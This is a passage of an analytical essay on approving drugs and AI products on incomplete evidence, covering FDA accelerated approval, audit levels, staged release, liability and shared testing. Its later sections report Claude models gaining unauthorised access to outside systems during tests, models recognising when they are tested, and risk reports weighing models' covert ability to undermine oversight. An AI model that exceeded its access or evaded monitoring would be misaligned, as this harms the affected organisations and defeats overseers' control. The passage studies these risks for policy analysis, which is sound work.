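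Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. (A drug approved for several cancers counts several times.) By August 2024, 61% had become full approvals, 18% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still open. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal took a median of 3.8, but a quarter of the withdrawals took nearly eight years or longer.

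The original evidence was usually thin. Among the drugs that later won full approval, the median initial trial had 143 patients, and about two-thirds of the initial trials had no comparison group. The confirmatory trials didn't always supply what was missing. Only a third showed that patients lived longer, and of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement. On a European scale of clinical benefit, nearly half the drugs rated high at full approval and nearly a quarter rated low.

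Drugs that lengthened lives took a median of 2.2 years to receive full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients should treat a long delay as a warning.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 older Americans received cancer drugs through Medicare before the evidence for those drugs was complete. The estimate covers drugs given accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 17% of these patients received a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and only 45% received one that trials showed to lengthen life.

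Early access still gave these patients about 76,000 additional years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion, or $263,000 per year of life gained. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. The cost per year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. These totals are approximate because they come from a model that extrapolates survival from trial results, but the differences are far too large to be an artefact of the method. Provisional approval was excellent value for a few drugs and very poor value for many others, and the FDA could not reliably tell in advance which drugs would be good value.

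Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows that a provisional approval can stay in place for years after a confirmatory trial fails. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, based on a trial in which fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. A confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no reduction in premature births and no improvement in the babies' health. In 2020 the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval, but the manufacturer contested the proposal. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, more than three years after the confirmatory trial was published.

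### New routes for very rare diseases

For a disease with a few dozen patients, a large confirmatory trial may never be possible, so promising to run one later doesn't help. The FDA has recently proposed other ways to judge such drugs.

In September 2025 the FDA announced the Rare Disease Evidence Principles. FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary and Center Directors Tidmarsh and Prasad Announce 2 New Programs* (2025) explains that under these principles a company can generally show that a drug works with one good study, which may lack a comparison group, plus strong supporting evidence. That evidence might come from laboratory models, the drug's biological effects, or records of how the disease progresses without treatment. The drug must target the genetic defect that causes the disease. According to the FDA, the disease should also generally affect fewer than 1,000 American patients, cause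 rapid decline, and have no adequate alternative treatment.

A tiny study can be convincing if the effect is large enough. If one in ten patients stabilises without treatment, the chance that five out of five would do so is 1 in 100,000, so five successes in five treated patients would be strong evidence that the drug works. The same study provides very little evidence about safety. If none of the five patients has a particular serious side effect, the failure-free rule lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than 45% of patients.

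The limit of 1,000 patients drew criticism. BioSpace's *Rare Disease Experts See Futility in FDA’s Proposed Framework* quotes an analyst who had heard investors ask which companies even had a drug for such a small group.

In February 2026 the FDA followed with draft guidance on its "plausible mechanism framework", which covers treatments tailored to individual patients, such as gene editing, for genetic diseases whose cause is known. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that the draft creates no new approval pathway and that companies must still meet the existing legal standards. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway* said the framework would let the agency consider several diseases together in one trial if the treatments are similar. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*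 reports that a further draft in October covers gene-editing products that come in several versions, including versions developed under a single application to begin trials.

None of this guidance was final at the start of December 2026. Comments on the October draft closed on November 27. On October 14, the FDA (2026) had also begun a wider rethink called the Rare Disease Framework Initiative. MichBio's *FDA's Rare Disease Framework* describes the initiative as the start of a process rather than a finished pathway, with comments due by December 11. It also cites two regulatory lawyers who complain that the FDA already allows flexibility but applies it inconsistently. If they are right, a company can't plan on leniency, because it depends on which reviewers the company gets.

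Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' group, accepts flexibility in how companies generate evidence but would still require them to show that a drug works. The distinction is sound in principle but hard to enforce. A device sold under the humanitarian exemption carries a statement that nobody has shown it to be effective. A drug approved after one small study under the evidence principles carries no such statement, so if the FDA is less confident in it than usual, patients will find out only if the agency tells them.

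### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence they can place in an audit of an AI company.

| Level | How auditors work | A finding it could support | What it could miss | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months, mostly testing one system from outside | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
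| 2: moderate | Several months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
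| 4: very high | Continuously, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attached "very high uncertainty" to the prices and gave a single figure for the top two levels. They considered only the first level achievable at the time, and expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027. They recommended the first level as a minimum for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

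At the first level, auditors rely mainly on what the company tells them, and might read its account of how it decides to release a model. At the second, they check the records of actual decisions, interview staff in several departments, and verify that the model they tested is the one customers are using. On their estimates, this adds at least $400,000 to the price, but it is hard to see how anyone could detect carelessness without these checks.

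A higher level means that the finding is better founded, not that the company is safer. The finding could be that the safeguards are terrible. A higher level also doesn't establish a lower failure rate. Auditors at the second level might confirm that a company ran 3,000 tests exactly as it described, but under the failure-free rule those tests would still support a claim of no better than 1 failure in 1,000.

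Small developers also could not afford even the lowest level of audit. If the rope-tool firm commissioned one, it would have to charge each of its 300 subscribers at least $1,000 to recover the cost. An audit of the company that supplies its general model would be more affordable, because many customers could rely on it, but that audit would not cover ropes.

### Safeguards against a danger nobody has confirmed

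Most leading AI companies have policies that require stronger protections for a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The company tests the model, and if it is clearly below the threshold, ordinary safeguards are enough. This works as long as the test results are clear.

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. The company's policy required stricter protections for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for all its earlier models. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, but it had not established that the model could give such help either. It applied the stricter protections anyway and called the step precautionary and provisional. The protections included tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights, and classifiers,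 which are separate AI systems that check conversations and block help with such weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and applied the safeguards this required, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Adding safeguards before knowing whether a model is dangerous makes sense when they cost less than finding out. A study of whether a model helps novices make weapons needs many participants, expert supervision and a lot of time, and a new model may be out before the results are. Safeguards have drawbacks too, since they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate research. A company may accept those drawbacks for a model that turns out to be harmless, but waiting for proof of danger could allow enormous harm.

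A company that assumes its model is dangerous no longer needs evidence about the model's abilities, but it still needs evidence that the safeguards work. Safeguards are often easier to test. Testers can attack a classifier thousands of times in a week without making a weapon, and the developer can fix a weakness they find without retraining the model. But the attackers that matter are inventive and persistent, so a clean record against hired testers is weaker evidence than it would be if the safeguards only had to stop ordinary users.

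Both decisions were voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what twelve AI companies' published policies commit them to. It scored each policy against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot tell what "ruling out" a danger would require.

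Most of the policies also leave the important decisions open, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standards could justify another's. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. These scores cover only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But a customer could not have predicted from these documents what most of the companies would do when a test was inconclusive.

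As Stelling and colleagues describe, California now requires large frontier developers to publish these policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague promise is hard to break, the fine could even discourage companies from making precise ones.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a product to a few users and watch what happens before releasing it to the rest. This limits the harm if the product is unsafe, and the early use serves as a test.

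In the running example, suppose the first stage covers 10% of the product's eventual use, and that harm grows in proportion to use. In case C, this stage brings $0.7 million of benefit and $1 million of expected harm (5% of $20 million). If this stage always reveals an unsafe product, the developer can stop there when the product is unsafe and otherwise go on to the other 90% of use, which adds an expected $5.99 million. The total expected gain is $5.69 million, more than with either test.

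| Chance that the first stage reveals an unsafe product | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$0.91m | +$5.69m |
| 80% | −$0.87m | +$3.95m |
| 0% | −$8m | −$3m |

Staged release can therefore make even case B worth selling, but only if the first stage has about a 90% chance of exposing the problem. Developers have a reason to overestimate that chance, because they want to sell the product.

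Early use will probably reveal that a product is unsafe if it fails once in 1,000 uses, since it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 uses. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance is only 3%. Somebody also has to notice the failure. A chatbot that insults its users will soon attract complaints, but if a rope-inspection tool wrongly passes a rope, the rope may hold for years. The first users also have to resemble later ones, but companies tend to start with trusted customers, who are the least likely to try to misuse a product.

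The calculation fails if one user can cause the whole $200 million of harm. Limiting the product to a tenth of its use then makes a disaster less likely but no smaller, and the developer learns of the problem only after the harm has occurred. Staged release also exposes early users and the people around them to the first stage's $1 million of expected harm, and they may not know they are part of a test.

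Staged release is least useful for models with downloadable weights. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so finding a problem at the first stage prevents little of the harm. In 2019, OpenAI tried a form of staged release with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. It could have stopped before publishing a larger version, but it could not recall the ones already published.

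A safer order is to offer the model online first and publish the weights only at the end. But the online stage shows how people use the model with its safeguards on, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that estimating the upper limit of a system's risks depends on testing versions without safeguards. A developer that plans to publish weights needs to do that testing before releasing them, even if the earlier stages went smoothly.

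### When partial claims outlive their conditions

The main objection to partial assurance is that people stop observing its conditions over time. A provisional approval becomes permanent because nobody finishes the required study, and users come to treat a limited claim as a general one.

Developers have good reason not to finish testing once their product is on sale. In case C, the developer is by then earning the product's $2 million. Completing the perfect test would cost $3 million, and the result could affect sales only by ending them. A regulator can threaten to withdraw the product, but by then some users depend on it and will object. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists slow withdrawal after failed trials among the main criticisms of the accelerated approval programme, along with late trials and trials that again measure only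 surrogates. According to Naci and colleagues, companies used surrogate measures in the confirmatory trials for more than half of accelerated approvals, so the original doubt can remain even after full approval.

One remedy is to make the developer start the study before it can sell the product. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval won full approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Part of that difference is the head start, and companies with promising drugs may also begin trials sooner. Still, a trial already under way has funding and patients, which makes it much harder to abandon quietly. Since December 2022 the FDA has had the power to require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

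Provisional approval won't help a product in an orphan market. The developer of a cancer drug with growing sales can pay for the confirmatory trial out of early revenue, but the developer of a tool with 300 subscribers will be no better able to afford a $3 million study after two years on sale. Provisional approval suits developers who need time to wait for data. If developers lack money, the regulator has to arrange the funding at the start or accept that the study will never happen.

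Another remedy is to make approvals expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, for example because the company has given the model a new tool. This puts the burden on the developer, which loses its approval if it does nothing. But customers could also lose a product they rely on because of a minor update. If a regulator keeps granting extensions to spare them, approvals will again outlast the conditions they were based on.

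Misreading is harder to prevent, because a partial claim can be true and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this could happen with AI companies. Auditors might find a company's main product well controlled without examining a riskier version built for one customer. They might test a model with filters that the company later loosens. Or they might find the public service secure even though thieves could copy the model's weights from a research server. A reader could mistake any of these correct findings for a verdict on the whole company.

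Regulators have mostly responded with labels. Naci and colleagues urge the FDA to state clearly how uncertain the benefits of provisionally approved drugs are, as the humanitarian label does for devices. But a label protects only people who read it and can act on it. Patients can discuss a drug's label with a doctor, but cable car passengers never see the rope tool's instructions. They would be safer if the tool were designed not to assess types of rope on which the firm had never tested it.

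## Accepting a risk that has not been measured

After the cheap test in the previous section, the product in case C still had a 1 in 96 chance of being unsafe. Whoever approves it can weigh that risk against the benefit and take responsibility for the decision. Accepting a risk is harder when nobody has run a test that could measure it.

### Risk, uncertainty and unnoticed gaps

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called a danger a risk if people can work out its probability, and an uncertainty if they can't. One of his examples of a risk was the bursting of champagne bottles. Nobody can say which bottle will burst, but the producer knows roughly what share will, and treats the loss as an ordinary cost. An uncertainty is too unusual for anyone to calculate its probability from similar cases.

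A common reply is that decision-makers can always use their degree of belief as a probability. For a single product this gives the same answer as a measured figure, but for many products it can hide a large danger. Suppose a hundred developers each have a product like case A, with a 5% chance of being unsafe. If the 5% comes from long experience, about five products will be unsafe, and society gains about $100 million in total from releasing them all untested. Now suppose the 5% is a guess that combines a 75% chance that none of the products is unsafe with a 25% chance that 20% of them are. The expected gain is still $100 million, but society will either gain $200 million or lose $200 million. Finding out which before releasing any of the products would be worth $50 million.

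With known ignorance, the decision-maker can at least describe what is missing. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts received a high score for it, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. A high score means that the model's sense of being tested seemed to influence a choice it made. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Somebody relying on the audit knows about this gap and can leave a margin for it.

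Nobody can leave a margin for a specific gap they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

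A fast response doesn't help until somebody notices the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path to Anthropic models that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the path gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

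### "Reasonably practicable" in British law

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that it would cost too much to prop up every road. Lord Justice Asquith held that, before any accident happens, an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown that they were.

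The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, the proposed factors were up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high risks to the public. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure hundreds. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300 at the values HSE used in 2003. With a factor of ten, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000.

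Under HSE's guidance, whether a precaution is reasonable doesn't depend on the firm's finances, so one that is reasonable for a large company is reasonable for a five-person firm too.

In case A, the test costs $3 million and would prevent an expected harm of $1 million, so it is not worth buying under an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Under a factor of ten, the developer would have to buy the test or keep the product off the market. In case C, the test costs less than the $10 million of expected harm it would prevent, so the developer would have no excuse for skipping it under any of the factors.

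These calculations need a probability, which an untested product lacks. But in a British prosecution the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so not knowing the probability counts against the employer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work to carry out "any necessary research" to discover its risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. The limit of reasonable practicability does not apply to looking for risks, although people can still argue about how much research is necessary. It is also unclear whether software sold by itself counts as an article.

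Spending on knowledge can also show where protection is needed. In an example from Ashmore, a system fails if a certain part fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The part fails 1 time in 100,000 and the backup 1 time in 100. Engineers who can't measure the software often assume an implausibly low failure rate for it, so they spend the money on improving the single part, which looks like the main danger. If the evidence supports a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the software, and the software and backup fail independently, they will fail together 1 time in 10,000, which is ten times as often as the single part fails.

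### Who signs in the US military

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, ranks hazards by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. Each combination has a risk level, which determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree.

The standard treats software differently, because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine and past data do not predict it well. It replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, which ranges from acting on its own to having no effect on safety. Combining the degree of control with severity gives a criticality index, which determines how much safety work the developer must do. If the developer leaves some of that work undone, the index also determines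 the level of risk that somebody has to accept.

| Index | Safety work required | Risk level if work is left undone | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| 2 | The same, without the code analysis | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programs |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium | The program manager |
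| 4 | Safety testing | Low | The program manager |

If the rope tool could approve ropes by itself, it would probably have an index of 1, so selling it without the required work would need the acquisition chief's signature. If an inspector still examined every rope, the index would probably be 3, and a program manager could sign. This gives the manager a reason to understate the software's role. The required work also doesn't establish a failure rate, for the same reasons that Rushby questioned the levels of the aviation standard, but the risk from a missing test can't be treated as low just because nobody has measured it.

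### The argument for going ahead

People who want to release an untested product can argue that withholding it would also lead to deaths or lost benefits, that using it will produce the missing evidence, and that someone can stop any harm in time. The strength of these arguments depends on the product.

When a dying patient has no other treatment, the harm of refusing them an untested drug is obvious. The drug could still shorten the patient's life or make it more painful, but the patient can weigh this with a doctor. Under the US Right to Try Act of 2018, some patients can take a drug that has completed only a first-stage trial, without asking the FDA.

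Treating these patients produces limited evidence because each receives the drug individually, with no comparison group, so only a dramatic effect would stand out. The Act also bars the FDA from letting their outcomes delay or count against a drug's approval, unless it finds them critical to judging safety or the company asks it to use them. This encourages companies to supply the drug, but it discards some of the knowledge that was supposed to justify the risk. A doctor can stop the treatment if it goes badly, but that may be too late to help the patient.

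Refusing an AI tool that looks for a rare inherited disease in photographs of the eye means that some patients wait years for a diagnosis. But suppose a clinic uses the tool on 10,000 people, ten of whom have the disease, and it finds seven. The clinic confirms those seven with a genetic test and sends the other three home, so its records show no missed cases. Even if the clinic gave the genetic test to a random 1,000 of the people it had sent home, it would probably find none of the three. Using a tool can quickly reveal its false alarms while leaving its most dangerous errors hidden. Doctors can stop the harm from a missed case only if the disease is still treatable when the patient comes back.

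Refusing to release an AI model with downloadable weights deprives researchers and small firms of some benefit, but less if a similar model is already available. The argument for release is weakest for these models because the developer can neither monitor the copies in use nor recall them, whereas a decision to withhold the model is easy to reverse. Suppose the product in case C were such a model, the missing evidence would arrive within a year at no cost, and the delay would lose $1 million of the $7 million benefit. Waiting would then be worth an expected $5.7 million, compared with a loss of $3 million from releasing the model now.

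### The argument for refusing

The dying patient agrees to take the drug, but the cable car passengers haven't agreed to the use of the rope tool, because they have never heard of it. Opponents of untested release argue that nobody may impose an unmeasured danger on people who haven't agreed to it. Taken literally, this would rule out many ordinary activities, including driving, since pedestrians never agreed to traffic. But drivers and pedestrians are often the same people, and most of them benefit from roads. The case for requiring consent is stronger when one group benefits and another is put in danger, as in case A. A regulator can decide on behalf of people who can't be asked, but only if it knows that the risk is unmeasured.

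Opponents also object to judging a risk by its average harm. If the probability is a guess, the average is also a guess. Averaging also works only for losses that a society can survive. In case B, an expected harm of $10 million means a 5% chance of losing $200 million, and a society that makes many such decisions can absorb that loss occasionally. But a danger with a 1% chance each year of destroying a community leaves it only a 37% chance of lasting a century, however large the benefits in the years before.

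The precautionary principle turns this worry into a rule. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version forbids everything, including the precaution itself. For example, banning an untested drug may kill patients, so a strong version would prohibit both the drug and the ban.

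The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the rule applies. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only if there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond that worst case, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. For the dying patient, both options could end in death, so the rule gives no reason to refuse the drug. It gives a strong reason to withhold an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic, if nobody badly needs the model. People still have to decide which catastrophes are realistic enough to count, because otherwise an opponent could block any product by imagining a disaster.

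### When it pays not to know

If the law holds developers responsible only for dangers they knew about, a test can create a liability. In case B, even a free test would lower the developer's expected profit from $2 million to $1.9 million, because a bad result would stop the sale.

Some existing laws create an incentive not to look for problems. Americans who sell an older house must disclose any lead paint they know about, but don't have to test for it. Courts can triple the damages for deliberate patent infringement, and technology companies have long told their engineers not to read other companies' patents.

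People also avoid knowledge when no law is involved. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in which participants could easily learn how their decisions would affect somebody else. About 40% chose not to find out. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, so the figure can't be applied directly to companies, which have more money at stake but also face lawyers and regulators.

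Requiring companies to disclose what they find doesn't solve the problem. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Polinsky and Shavell show that companies may test less under such a rule, because they can no longer keep bad results to themselves. Companies that do test may hide the results anyway. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency received more than 10,000 hazard reports that the law had already required chemical companies to submit, after it offered them lower penalties for handing the reports over.

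Holding developers liable whether or not they knew of the danger removes the incentive to stay ignorant, at least for developers with enough assets to pay. Courts can also ask what a careful developer should have known. This works if courts can tell which tests a careful developer would have run, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to measure the danger.

### Whether insurers will price the risk

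An insurer that covers an untested product has to put a price on the unmeasured risk. Suppose it thinks the product in case A has between a 1% and a 20% chance of causing its $20 million of harm. The expected payout is then between $0.2 million and $4 million. The developer earns only $2 million, so it could afford cover at the lower end but not the upper end. Surveys of underwriters have found that they charge more when the probability of a loss is unclear, even if their best estimate of that probability is the same.

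Insurers may also refuse to cover more than a small part of the loss. When the first American nuclear power plants were being built, private insurers had almost no accident data and would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

At the start of 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Other companies were selling specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool first, which gives the insurer a baseline.

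Insurance of this kind depends on testing, so the rope-tool firm cannot avoid the cost of a study by buying it. Insurers also worry that thousands of products built on the same general model could fail at once. They can spread the cost of independent accidents among their customers, but one fault in a shared model could produce claims from most of them in the same week.

### How AI developers justified going ahead in 2026

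Some leading AI companies now publish their reasons for going ahead with incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models that existed on July 15, including Model 2, an unreleased model that only the company's staff use. One part considers whether a model might contribute to a catastrophe by misusing its access to an organisation's systems. For each kind of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic breaks the risk down into the probability that the behaviour occurs, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent, and then argues that enough of these factors are low.

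The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if this one is false. This shared dependence could greatly increase the total risk. If three safeguards each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail 1 time in 1,000. If all three also relied on an assumption that had a 5% chance of being false, they would fail together at least 5% of the time.

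The report lists this as one of four main limitations. The other three are that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and that some misaligned behaviour might appear only in circumstances that nobody tested. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it rated the risk "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had added to its uncertainty. This was a sensible response to discovering a gap, but a company that searched less carefully could have kept the better rating.

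In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating but disputes several of the arguments. Anthropic relies on its monitoring to reveal serious misbehaviour, yet it didn't notice the internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review. He also thinks that listing eight ways a catastrophe could happen doesn't show that every other way is unlikely. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

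METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore judge whether the arguments held together, but could not check the underlying records. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

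In November, METR examined whether the models could dangerously speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research in the same August report. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. If they do, the threshold shows what risk a company was willing to accept when it wrote the policy, but may not limit the risk it accepts later.

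The public can't examine most of the evidence for METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

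An earlier review shows how a company can reach the right conclusion without adequate evidence. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research as very low. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that was not available when Anthropic released the model, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

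METR's independence has limits too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the pilot covering several companies, acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with the companies it assesses. This dependence made METR slower to challenge redactions and influenced the design of the pilot, which offered participants a "silent exit".

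## Shared and publicly funded testing

A test that no single developer can afford may be cheap for ten developers who split the bill, or for a government that pays on behalf of everyone the product could help or harm. Farmers, chemical companies and car insurers have paid for tests in these ways for decades, but AI developers and governments have only recently begun to do so for AI.

### Why each developer waits for somebody else to pay

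A published test result is what economists call a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. If one firm discovers that a general AI model misjudges photographs of wet steel and publishes the result, every firm that builds inspection tools on the model can use it, whether or not it helped pay for the test. But a firm deciding whether to buy the test counts only its own gain, so it may turn down a test whose value to the whole industry is far greater than its price.

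Even a firm that could profitably pay for a test alone has a reason to wait, since a rival might pay first. The firm could keep the result secret so that nobody else benefits, but then its rivals would have to pay for the same test or go without. Secrecy does the most damage when the result is bad, because rivals keep selling products with a fault that one firm knows about.

### Ten products and one test

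In case B of the running example, the $3 million test costs more than the $2 million product is worth, so the developer does best to withhold the product. Suppose ten developers each have a product like this, all built on the same component, and only the component could make them unsafe. One test of the component covers all ten products, and if the developers split the cost equally, each pays $0.3 million. The expected benefit of each product is still $1.9 million, so each has an expected net gain of $1.6 million, compared with zero if it is withheld.

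| Case | Best choice for one product alone | Net result alone | Net result per product when ten share the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release untested | +$1m | +$1.6m |
| B | Withhold | 0 | +$1.6m |
| C | Test | +$3.65m | +$6.35m |

Two products are enough to justify the perfect test in case B, because each product's share of the cost would be $1.5 million and its expected benefit $1.9 million. Case A needs four products, because the net benefit of testing each one has to exceed the $1 million gain from releasing it untested. In case C, two developers who split the cost of the test can each expect to earn $0.4 million, so they no longer need a subsidy.

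Getting ten developers to agree is harder. Once nine have committed to the test, the tenth can save $0.3 million by refusing, and still learn the result if the others publish it. A contract that binds nobody until all ten have signed removes this incentive, but it lets any developer hold out for better terms. A regulator can instead accept the result only from developers who paid a share, as the EU does for chemicals.

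### When one result does not cover ten products

The calculation fails if the products differ in a way that affects safety. Developers often fine-tune a shared AI model by training it further on their own examples, or give it tools such as a web browser. Fine-tuning can change the model's answers, and a mistake that was harmless in a chat window may do damage once the model can act on it.

Small differences matter a lot when the possible harm is large. Suppose the shared model passes its test, but each developer's changes have a 0.5% chance of making the product unsafe. In case B, this adds $1 million of expected harm (0.5% of $200 million) to each product that goes on sale, and the net gain falls from $1.6 million to $0.65 million. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm equals the product's benefit, and the developers should withhold all ten products.

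The same model can also be safer in one company than in another. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, risk can depend on whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

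Developers can share the expensive materials for a test even when they can't share its result. The rope-tool firm's main expense is its collection of cut-open ropes. Every firm with a rope tool could use the photographs and records from that collection, and would pay only to run its own tool on them and check the answers.

### Pesticide studies for small crops

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve a pesticide for each crop it is used on, and approval requires studies of how much residue stays on the food. Sales for maize or soybeans easily cover the cost of these studies, but sales for mint or radishes often don't. American law treats a use as minor if the crop covers fewer than 300,000 acres, or if the use offers the manufacturer too little economic incentive and meets certain other conditions. This second definition is similar to the original definition of an orphan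 drug.

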